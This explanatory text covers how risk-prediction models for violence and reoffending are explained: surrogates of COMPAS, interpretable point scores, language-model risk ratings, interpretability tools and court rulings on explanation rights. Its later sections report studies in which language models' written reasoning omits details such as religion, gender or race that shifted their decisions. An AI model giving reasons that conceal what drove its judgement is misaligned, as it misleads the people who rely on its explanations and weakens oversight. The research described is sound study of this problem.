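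The small network from the first section gives a high score only to men who have a previous violent arrest (x1) and are under 25 (x2). Suppose that in some sample, the men on probation (x3) are exactly those with a previous violent arrest. The surrogate 4·x2·x3 − 3 then reproduces every logit in the sample, even though it replaces the arrest with probation, which never affects the network's score. A man under 25 with a previous violent arrest who is not on probation would reveal the mistake, because the network gives him 0.73 and the surrogate gives him 0.05. Someone with access to the network could make up such a case and run it, but outsiders have only the scores that COMPAS gave to real people.

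A surrogate can also go wrong because it lacks some of the original inputs. Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of two other attempts to explain COMPAS, one with linear models and one with a generalised additive model. They think the additive model had the right form. But if younger people answer the survey questions differently, a model without those answers will attribute the answers' effect to age. Its curve for age could then predict the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS uses age.

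One solution is to examine many surrogates. Rudin and colleagues describe a study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that considered all models of a certain kind that approximate COMPAS well, and found those that depend most and least on race. This gives a range of possible dependence, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single coefficient. The range covers only the kinds of model and inputs the researchers considered, so the real formula's dependence on race could still fall outside it.

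### The argument for interpretable models

In response to these problems, Rudin argues that courts should use models that people can read without a surrogate. She made the same argument for high-stakes decisions in general in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, whose title begins "Stop explaining black box machine learning models". Her argument is strongest if an interpretable model predicts as well as the black box, because a court then loses no accuracy by using it. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies of reoffending in which short models based on age and past crimes predicted as well as black boxes.

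If a surrogate matches the black box in every possible case, the court can use it instead of the black box. Otherwise, some people will get an explanation of a score they did not receive.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a short model. If each of 137 answers has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 75 per cent of forms contain at least one mistake. With six answers, 6 per cent do. Only about 40 per cent of the longer forms would have two or more mistakes, so Rudin and colleagues go too far when they suggest that this error rate could put several on almost every form. But even one mistake can matter. They describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He could not show that the error had changed his score, because he did not have the formula.

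They also found defendants with long records and very low scores. One had 40 prior charges and a violence score of 1. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left something out, because age and age at first arrest are the only factors that can lower a score. With a public formula, they could have recalculated the scores to check whether the data was wrong or incomplete.

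A judge may also need to combine a score with other information. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so someone accused of kidnapping can get the lowest score if he has no criminal record. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes the charge. With a published point score, the judge can see what is missing, but must still decide how much the charge should count.

### Replies to the argument

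One objection is that short models do not suit some kinds of data. Age and past arrests mean something on their own, but a single pixel in an image does not, and neither does the 212th number in a document vector from a psychiatric ward. An interpretable model of an image would first need another model to identify meaningful objects in it, and that model might be a black box. The objection applies less clearly to text. In Utrecht, readable topics predicted ward violence about as well as document vectors did, and the word list for conflict deaths was almost as accurate as the networks it came from. The objection therefore has to be tested for each kind of data, and it is weak for criminal records, which already consist of named facts.

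Another objection is that companies will not develop risk scores unless they can keep the formulas secret. Rudin and colleagues reply that machine learning can produce equally good models from existing data, and that academics have been willing to do the work. The reply is convincing for the formula itself. A court also needs someone to train staff, maintain software and test the score on local people, but a company could charge for those services and still publish the formula. The Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a public point score used in several American jurisdictions, shows that a risk score can spread without secrecy.

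A third reply is that an imperfect explanation can be good enough for some purposes. LIME helped researchers notice that a text classifier relied on message headers, and plots of a war-forecasting network suggested interactions that researchers could test in a regression. These explanations only had to suggest something to check. But a prisoner who wants to contest a score needs an explanation that is correct for his own case, not just for most prisoners. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make explanation methods give misleading results, which matters if the organisation explaining a model has an interest in making it look acceptable.

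These replies narrow Rudin's argument but don't refute it for scores like COMPAS. Its weakest point is the assumption about accuracy, because whether that assumption holds depends on what the model predicts.

### Point scores for violent offences

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, tested the assumption on 33,796 people released from prison in 15 American states in 1994. They used 48 yes/no inputs to predict arrests over the next three years. Their method, called SLIM, searches for a point score with at most eight inputs, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

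(W⁺/N) × missed cases + (W⁻/N) × false alarms + C₀ × number of inputs + ε × total size of the points

N is the number of people, and W⁺ and W⁻ set how much each kind of mistake counts. Increasing W⁺ produces a score that misses fewer people but gives more false alarms. The researchers made C₀ and ε so small that the program never sacrificed accuracy for a shorter score, though the score could still use at most eight inputs. The search takes hours because the points must be whole numbers, so they can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way a network's weights can.

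The point score for fatal violence, which means an arrest for murder or manslaughter, has six inputs.

| Input | Points |
| --- | --- |
| First confined at 17 or younger | 5 |
| Earlier arrest involving firearms | 3 |
| First confined at 18 to 24 | 2 |
| Earlier arrest for a felony | 2 |
| Released at 18 to 24 | 1 |
| Earlier arrest for drugs | 1 |

The model flags a man as likely to be arrested for fatal violence if his points total more than 4. A man first confined at 16 gets 5 points from that fact alone. A man first confined at 20, with an earlier felony arrest, has 4 points and is not flagged, but an earlier drug arrest would take him to 5. Anyone can do this calculation and see which facts decided the result.

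On test data that was not used for training, the point score identified 55.4 per cent of the people later arrested for fatal violence and wrongly flagged 35.5 per cent of the others. The comparison model was Lasso, a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients and sets some to zero. It used 42 inputs, and it identified 68.9 per cent of the first group and wrongly flagged 44.5 per cent of the second.

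Lasso found more of the people arrested for fatal violence but also raised more false alarms, so these results don't show which model is better. The percentages are consistent with a test group in which 74 people were arrested for fatal violence, of whom the point score found 41 and Lasso found 51. Lasso's ten extra correct predictions came with about 1,000 extra false alarms. Which model is preferable depends on whether finding one more such person justifies more than 100 extra false alarms. The researchers could also have changed either model's balance of mistakes by choosing another threshold or other values of W⁺ and W⁻.

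The point score and Lasso can be compared directly in cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly held back part of the training data, because both models wrongly flagged 42.4 per cent. Lasso did slightly better, finding 67.6 per cent of the violent people compared with 64.2 per cent for the point score. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients without setting them to zero, beat the point score on both test figures, with 62.2 per cent identified and 34.0 per cent wrongly flagged. But it found only five more of the 74 violent people in the test data, a difference that could easily be chance.

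The table compares the methods' AUC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, for the four violent outcomes on the test data. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are hard to read.

| Outcome | Share arrested (%) | Point score | Lasso | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General violence | 19.1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
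| Sexual violence | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The point scores lost almost no predictive performance on the first three outcomes. On fatal violence, boosted trees outperformed the point score by 0.08 in the test data but only 0.02 in cross-validation, and with so few cases neither figure is precise. Requiring an interpretable model may therefore reduce predictive performance when the outcome is very rare. By the counts above, only about 1 in 100 of the people the point score flagged was later arrested for fatal violence, which is its most serious limitation and is unrelated to its readability.

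*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer data on defendants awaiting trial in Broward County and Kentucky. Its models predicted six kinds of offence, including violent ones, over six months and two years, counting only offences that led to a conviction. Black-box models were not significantly better than interpretable ones for any of the 12 combinations of offence and time period. The interpretable models generally did better than COMPAS and the Arnold assessment. They also give probabilities, unlike the earlier point scores, so researchers can check their calibration.

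Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one place tended to predict less well in the other, as the exchanged ward models did in the Netherlands. They recommend training a model for each place and updating it over time. A readable formula makes it easier to see which inputs might mean something different elsewhere, though it doesn't prevent the problem.

Rudin co-wrote both comparisons, and Zeng and colleagues did not test a neural network. But simpler models also did well against networks in Gordon's prison study and in the 2004 exchange about war forecasts. The wider literature is divided. Zeng and colleagues cite Berk and Bleich, who claim that complex methods are substantially more accurate, and Tollenaar and van der Heijden, who found that such methods have no real advantage over traditional statistics if people prepare the data well.

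A point score shows exactly what a prediction depends on and how it is calculated, but not why the inputs predict violence. In the point score for domestic violence, a record of misconduct in prison subtracts five points. Misconduct probably doesn't make anyone less violent at home. The states that recorded misconduct may have been less likely to label an arrest as domestic violence. Finding the cause of the pattern requires other evidence.

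### Neural networks built to be readable

A neural network can also be interpretable if its designers restrict its structure. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs:

logit = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(number of arrests) + f₃(months served) + …

The weights inside each small network are as hard to read as Gordon's, but an analyst doesn't need to read them because each network has only one input. A graph of the network's output against that input shows everything it does. The graph for age might fall steeply until 22 and then level off, like the curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed for COMPAS. To explain a man's score, an analyst reads one number from each graph and adds them up.

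These graphs look like the partial dependence plots described earlier, but they are exact rather than averages, because in an additive model one more arrest changes the logit by the same amount for everyone with the same number of earlier arrests. The Explainable Boosting Machine, one of the models Wang and colleagues used, also adds up curves, but learns them with decision trees.

A purely additive model, however, cannot represent interactions, such as the one between age and arrest in the small example network. Designers can represent that interaction by adding a small network that takes both age and arrest as inputs, and they can draw its output as a map. But 60 inputs form 1,770 pairs, too many maps for anyone to study, so designers must choose a few. Interactions among three or more inputs are even harder to draw.

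Correlated inputs are also still a problem. If age and number of arrests rise together, one training run may put most of the effect into the age graph and another may put it into the arrests graph. Each set of graphs correctly describes its own model, but neither shows the only pattern that fits the data.

### Equally accurate models with different answers

Zeng and colleagues found that most of their methods were about equally accurate at predicting arrests in general. They connected this to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many equally good models. This made them optimistic because one of those models may be simple enough to read. Models that are about equally accurate can also give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity.

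Models with similar accuracy can give different predictions for the same person, which is a concern for anyone being scored. Zeng and colleagues published two models for general violence with similar accuracy, a point score and a Lasso model. The point score identified 76.7 per cent of the people later arrested and wrongly flagged 45.4 per cent of the others. The Lasso model identified 79.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 45.5 per cent. Yet the two published formulas give opposite results when applied to two invented men.

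| | First man | Second man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at release | 35 | 22 |
| Earlier arrests | One, for a violent felony | At least five, for property and public-order offences, both felonies and misdemeanours, none violent |
| Age at first arrest and first confinement | 26 and 31 | 16 and 19 |
| Point score (flagged if above 7) | 8, flagged | 7, not flagged |
| Lasso total (flagged if above 0) | −0.46, not flagged | 0.53, flagged |

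Both men served between 13 and 24 months, left prison on parole and had no other features that the models use. The point score gives 8 points for any earlier arrest for violence, which is enough to flag the first man. Lasso also counts that arrest but lowers his score for his age. The second man gets 5 points for a misdemeanour and 2 for a property offence, which leaves him just below the limit. Lasso also raises his score for his youth, his early first arrest and several other facts that the point score does not use.

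Two models can have similar error rates and still disagree about many people. Each of these models wrongly flagged about 45 per cent of the people who were not arrested for violence. They could have flagged the same people or two almost entirely separate groups. If the groups were separate, the models would disagree on 91 per cent of the people not arrested for violence. The real figure is probably much lower, because both models rely heavily on earlier violence. To find it, a researcher would need to run both models on everyone in the data and count the disagreements.

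Multiplicity also limits explanations. A faithful explanation of the first man's point score would show that his earlier arrest for violence was decisive, but not why a court should use the point score instead of Lasso, which would not have flagged him. The same problem arises with two neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights, but the reason they disagree is much harder to find.

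A court could train several good models and flag a person only if they all predict violence, or refer cases where they disagree to a human assessor. Flagging only when all the models predict violence would reduce false alarms but miss more people who go on to be violent. Averaging the scores would give each person a single result, but it would hide the disagreement and could turn several readable formulas into one that is harder to read. If a court chooses one model, it can at least publish the alternatives it rejected and the share of people whose result would have been different under them.

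## Language models that judge risk and state their reasons

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can explain a risk rating in ordinary sentences, whereas a point score explains one through its arithmetic. A user can give an LLM a case file, ask how likely the person is to be violent, and get a number with a paragraph of reasons, without first training it on records of violence. The reasons are easy to read, but the LLM generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe how it arrived at the number.

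### GPT-5 and 113 parole hearings

In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven LLMs the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked how likely each person was to be arrested again. They compared the answers with predictions from a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 predicted better than the machine-learning model without having been trained on arrest outcomes, but its stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

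The outcome was any new arrest, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5 predicts violence. GPT-5 also had the transcripts while the other model had administrative data, so GPT-5's advantage may come from better information rather than better use of it. Training a statistical model on the transcripts would help to distinguish these explanations.

A sample of 113 is also small. If 30 of these people were rearrested and a model's true AUC was 0.70, its measured AUC could easily fall between 0.58 and 0.82. Testing both models on the same people reduces this uncertainty, but if GPT-5 was the best of seven, part of its lead may be luck.

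Arrest records also show only what happened to people whom a parole board released. In an earlier study, Laqueur and Copus used a statistical model to estimate that a board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, including arrests for violent felonies. That estimate depends on predictions for people who stayed in prison, which nobody can check against outcomes.

Other comparisons are less favourable to LLMs. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that LLMs alone were no better than people or COMPAS at predicting reoffending in the COMPAS data. Giving the models COMPAS scores or human decisions improved their accuracy, but not enough for practical use.

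*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether an LLM's general knowledge could improve predictions of reoffending in data from a sentencing study. The LLM's predictions explained no more of the variation in reoffending than the ordinary data on defendants already did. Past offending did not predict reoffending in this sample, although earlier research has linked the two. A defendant's long record would therefore have been a plausible reason for a high risk rating, but it would not have helped identify who reoffended.

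### What three chatbots wrote about invented offenders

In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) looked more closely at written reasons about violence. Three chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) and three criminologists rated ten invented offenders from 1 to 5. They used the framework of the HCR-20, a checklist of 20 risk factors that leaves the final judgement to the assessor, though the chatbots did not receive its manual.

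The chatbots gave an average rating of 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. The chatbots also agreed with each other more than the criminologists did, with a reliability of 0.79 compared with 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. The offenders were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the ratings against. Chatbots trained on similar text could agree because they make the same mistakes. The published breakdown of ratings also contains an error, because it lists 15 per cent of the criminologists' 30 assessments at the lowest rating, which would be 4.5 assessments.

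Farber counted the risk factors in the assessments. Prior violence came up an average of 7.3 times for each chatbot and 4.3 times for each criminologist. In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient's impulse control had improved over six months, while Claude's assessment cited his repeated violence as a sign of high risk. Farber concluded that the chatbots weighted historical factors almost twice as heavily as the criminologists did.

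Counting how often a chatbot mentions a factor doesn't show how much that factor changes its rating. A chatbot could mention prior violence in every assessment and give the same ratings if the cases left it out. To measure the effect of prior violence, a researcher would delete it from a case, ask for a new rating and compare the two.

### How a convincing reason can misdescribe the model

An LLM generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the LLM gives its rating first, it then generates reasons that fit that rating. Its training data contain many documents in which people justify such judgements, so it could also generate a convincing paragraph for the opposite rating.

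Many LLMs instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer then depends on both the reasoning and the case file, so a detail in the file can affect the rating without appearing in the reasoning. For example, an LLM might discuss a man's arrests and drinking and put his risk at 70 per cent. If his address is changed, it might discuss the same arrests and drinking but put the risk at 50 per cent. Both explanations would sound sensible, but neither would mention that the address affected the rating.

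*AgenticSimLaw* (2026) describes a simulated courtroom debate between LLMs, meant to make predictions of rearrest within three years more explainable. The debate gives readers more arguments to examine, but the prediction could still depend on a detail that none of the LLMs mentions.

Some researchers defend monitoring the chain of thought by arguing that a model needs it to solve sufficiently complex tasks. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reply that written reasoning can be necessary and still leave out some of what the model uses. The defence may also not apply to risk ratings, because an LLM can give a rating without writing any reasoning.

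### Changing one detail and reading the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven LLMs on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their procedure has four steps.

1. An LLM reads a few cases and suggests details that might influence the decision, such as religion.
2. For each detail, it writes two versions of many cases, one with the detail and one without it or with a contrasting one.
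3. The model under test decides both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decisions differ.
4. Another LLM checks whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the detail as a justification. Repeating the detail doesn't count, but calling it irrelevant does.

The researchers report a detail as a hidden influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

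In the loan task, across 2,500 applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debts as an overwhelming problem in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points in at least one test and usually did not cite gender.

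The 12.4 per cent is easy to misread because a borderline decision can change after any small edit. A difference of 3.7 points, or about 92 applications, could arise if 224 applications succeeded only with the minority religion and 132 only with the other. Many of these 356 changed decisions might have nothing to do with religion, and the reasoning would then be right not to mention it. But if the reasoning cited religion in 44 of the 356 (12.4 per cent), at least 48 of the 92 extra approvals would still lack an explanation that mentioned it.

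Across the three tasks, when a detail in the results tables did not count as a hidden influence on a particular model, it was usually because the model cited that detail too often in its reasoning. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

The same procedure would work for violence ratings, although these experiments did not include any. A researcher could change the ethnicity or neighbourhood in a set of psychiatric notes and see whether the model's ratings and reasons change. This would show only whether the ratings depend on the details the researcher thought to change.

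### Explanations that can be checked against code

An LLM can also write the code for a statistical risk model instead of rating people itself. Anyone who can read the code can then check the explanation against it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic write such code and tested whether the LLMs allowed for how past decisions affect the recorded outcomes.

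Imagine 100 children with similar records, all reported to a child-welfare agency. Social workers investigated 80 of the reports, and 8 of those children later came to harm. They took no action on the other 20, and 10 of those children came to harm. A model trained on all 100 would learn a risk of 18 per cent, but someone deciding whether to ignore a new report needs to know the risk without an investigation, which is 50 per cent. The following formula gives that risk:

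risk without intervention, for a given record = observed risk among people with that record who received no intervention

The formula assumes that, among children with the same record, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk they would have faced without an investigation. It also requires that some children with each kind of record were not investigated. The same problem arises in predicting ward violence if staff sedate the patients they consider dangerous and the drugs prevent assaults.

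When the prompt did not hint that past decisions affect outcomes, none of the older models' code for child welfare accounted for this, and 23 per cent of the newer models' code did. In 57 per cent of the newer models' responses (86 of 150), the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it. When the prompt specified the quantity to predict, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of the code was suitable.

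Some of these explanations accurately said that the code predicted risk under past decisions, but a reader could easily see the problem mentioned and assume the code had solved it. Analysts may not catch such mistakes, because they tend to accept an LLM's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their LLM agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86 per cent of choices about how to set up an analysis.

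### Facts that a network encodes without using

When an LLM rates a case itself, there is no short program to compare with its explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation from the values of the network's hidden units as it processes a case. Most of this research is on general language models, so its application to violence predictors below is extrapolation, except for one experiment in which an LLM judged whether patients might become belligerent.

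A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a fact about a case from the network's activity, using cases where the fact is known. The method works best if the fact corresponds to a direction in the activity, which is a fixed combination of many units that rises when the fact is present. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes this idea as the basis of a large body of research and uses such directions to detect and control bias in LLMs that evaluate texts.

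A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the score. In the small network from the first section, whose logit is 4·h1 + h2 − h3 − 3, a probe would detect probation perfectly from h2 or h3, even though their effects on the score cancel. Likewise, a probe might recover a patient's race from the activity of a network that predicts ward violence from notes that never state it. This would show that the network encodes race, but not that it uses race in the score. A probe could also miss information that the network encodes in a way that a linear formula can't read.

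### Units that respond to several concepts

Reading units one at a time is difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the first network's activity using only a few of its own hidden units at a time. These units are called latents or features. A common version minimises this total:

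squared difference between the activity and its reconstruction + λ × total activity of the features

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Researchers name each feature after training, based on the texts that activate it most, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

Suppose a violence predictor has two hidden units. Threats in a note activate the first, poor sleep activates the second, and a weapon activates both equally. The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both threats and weapons. If both units have a value of 0.7, the autoencoder could represent this with a weapon feature at a strength of about 1, or with threat and sleep features at 0.7 each. Training favours the weapon feature because its strength is less than the other two features' total of 1.4. That choice is wrong for a patient who made threats, slept badly and had no weapon.

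The features therefore depend on an assumption that few concepts are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025), a study of religion, violence and geography in LLMs, calls the idea that features correspond to real concepts in the model a hypothesis. A concept can also split among several features. A general "aggression" feature might fail to activate when a more specific "kicking" feature activates in its place, a problem called absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites research on both problems.

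The autoencoder also loses some of the activity, and even a small reconstruction error can remove information that the violence score depends on. Suppose two units have values of 10 and 1, and the autoencoder reproduces them as 10 and 0. It has captured 99 per cent of the activity by the usual squared measure, but if the score depends only on the second unit, the autoencoder has lost everything relevant to the score. Researchers can check for this by replacing the original activity in the network with the reconstruction and seeing whether the score changes.

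A probe on the original activity avoids this loss. Someone who already suspects that a predictor encodes race should therefore start with a probe, then test whether the autoencoder's features do better on new patients. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for.

### Interventions inside the network

Researchers can test whether the network uses a piece of activity by changing that activity and seeing how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two cases and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. The table shows the results of doing this in the small network for a 22-year-old man who has a previous violent arrest and is on probation.

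| Change | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.73 |
| Copy h1 from a man of 40 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Copy h2 from a man not on probation | −2 | 0.12 |
| Copy h2 and h3 from a man not on probation | 1 | 0.73 |
| Delete probation from his record | 1 | 0.73 |

Copying h1 shows, correctly, that the network uses the combination of youth and arrest. Copying h2 alone lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12, which could lead a researcher to conclude that probation raises the score. But h2 and h3 are always equal in this network, so changing only h2 creates a state that no real record could produce. Copying h2 and h3 together gives the right answer. In a network with thousands of units, researchers often don't know which ones to change together.

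A circuit is a group of units or larger components that together carry out part of a network's computation. Patching can help trace a circuit, but *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on which inputs researchers compare, how large a part of the network they change and how they measure the effect. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) adds that interventions often fail on unfamiliar inputs and that findings may apply to only one model. A circuit found in a predictor trained in Utrecht might not exist in one trained in Rotterdam, or in the same model after retraining.

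### A feature linked to Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, combined a probe, a sparse autoencoder and an intervention. They studied two versions of Gemma 2, a small LLM from Google, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features. Their experiment comes closest to applying these methods to a violence predictor, although Gemma was not built to predict violence and they did not compare its answers with what patients later did.

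They first ran hospital discharge summaries through the model and trained a probe on the autoencoder's features to predict whether a patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature alone had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. The smaller model's feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with police and cocaine use.

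They also found that a feature's published label can be misleading in medical text. For example, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements.

The researchers then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent, and increased the feature linked to Black patients while the models processed the notes:

new value of the feature = old value + α × highest value of any feature

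The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature linked to white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. Both interventions replaced the original activity with a reconstruction, so reconstruction error alone is unlikely to explain the large increases.

The experiment shows that the feature can affect the answer, but the increases don't measure how much a patient's race affects an ordinary rating. Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly because it produced many "yes" answers. They describe the intervention as changing only race, but the feature also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds, so increasing it may have made the model treat the patient as someone with a violent past. Stating a different race in otherwise identical notes would be a cleaner test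 of whether race changes the belligerence rating.

The prompt told the models to state the patient's race first, and after the intervention most or all of the responses said the patient was Black. Yet none of the reasoning contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one example, the answer changed from no to yes, and the reasons given were stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A search for particular words could miss an indirect reference, but a clinician reading that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race was involved.

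Finding the feature did not give the researchers a reliable way to remove the bias. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88 per cent were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64 per cent, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46 per cent. Switching off features worked less well on more realistic tasks, such as judging risk from a patient's notes, and Ahsan and Wallace leave open whether it works any better than a carefully written prompt.

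## What a person scored as dangerous can be told

The methods described so far require access to the model, or at least to its scores for many people. A defendant usually has only his own score, and the law determines what else he can find out. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on whether a judge may use a COMPAS score when the company that makes it keeps the formula secret.

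### What Eric Loomis could see

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

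Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, such as 12 previous arrests, but not how Northpointe weighted the answers. He and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared his score with those of other men. These two uses would probably move a man's score in opposite directions. Counting being male as a risk factor would raise it. Comparing him only with men would lower it if men have higher raw scores on average, because the same raw score would then rank lower among men than among women.

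The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 answers and use other information to argue that his scores were wrong. This lets a defendant correct the data but not dispute the calculation. A defendant whose answers were all accurate would have nothing to correct, even if the formula gave far too much weight to an early first arrest.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The trial judge said Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court upheld it.

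Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular checks as populations change.
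- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are the same in every defendant's report, so they help a judge decide how far to trust COMPAS in general but don't explain why Loomis scored high. The court quoted the state's guidance that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without any violent offence. A judge who sees only a bar chart could mistake such a score for evidence of past violence.

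Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it, so the company's secrecy was only part of the reason the judges knew so little.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

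European data-protection law gives people a stronger right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested her credit was very good.

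An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm should give the woman it had scored her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The European court, by contrast, held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because she needed to understand the reasons for the decision in order to contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company has to explain its model even if the model is complex. Giving a prisoner the 1,577 numbers in Gordon's network would not meet this standard.

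The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. In the terms used for explanation methods, the explanation must be faithful. But a person who receives a short explanation has little means of checking that it is faithful, and the expert's longer list was meant to allow that check. The court left part of the checking to the regulator or a court. A company that claims a trade secret must show one of them the information, and that body decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the Loomis case, by contrast, even the judges did not see the formula.

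The ruling would not have given Loomis the same right in Europe, because it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a separate directive governs data that police and criminal courts use to prevent or punish crime. The right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. The court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, but the decision of a judge who weighs a score against other evidence probably does not qualify.

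### The smallest change that would alter the result

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have led to a different result. This resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to a person's data that would alter the outcome. For a person with inputs x, a computer searches for other inputs x′ that

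minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≤ threshold

Suppose a court treats any score above 0.50 as high. The small example network gives a high score only to people under 25 who have a previous violent arrest. A 22-year-old man who has such an arrest and is on probation scores 0.73. Removing the arrest or changing his age to 25 lowers his score to 0.05, while ending his probation doesn't change it. He can therefore be told that his score would have been low if he had been 25 or over, or if he had had no previous violent arrest.

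This explanation is correct and short, and anyone with access to the network can check it by running the network again. It also avoids the choice of baseline that makes Shapley values hard to read. But it gives the man no course of action, because he can't undo an arrest and would have to wait three years to turn 25.

The counterfactual about his arrest is still useful if the record is wrong. If the arrest belongs to someone else with the same name, he knows that correcting it would change the result, and that disputing his probation status would not. If the agency told him only the counterfactual about his age, its explanation would be true but would omit the entry he could challenge. There may be hundreds of counterfactuals for a network with 60 inputs, so whoever selects which ones to show strongly influences what a person thinks of contesting.

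The search also depends on how the analyst measures distance and where the court sets the threshold. The analyst has to decide whether three years of age is a bigger or smaller change than one arrest, because the network doesn't determine this. The lowest score the example network can give is just under 0.05, so if the court set the threshold at 0.04, no change to the man's record would bring his score below it.

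Some counterfactual explanations would be bad advice. In Zeng and colleagues' point score for fatal violence, a man first confined at 20 who has an earlier felony arrest is one point short of being flagged as dangerous. Leaving prison before he turns 25 adds that point. If he leaves at 24, one correct explanation of his result is that he would not have been flagged if he had stayed in prison for another year.

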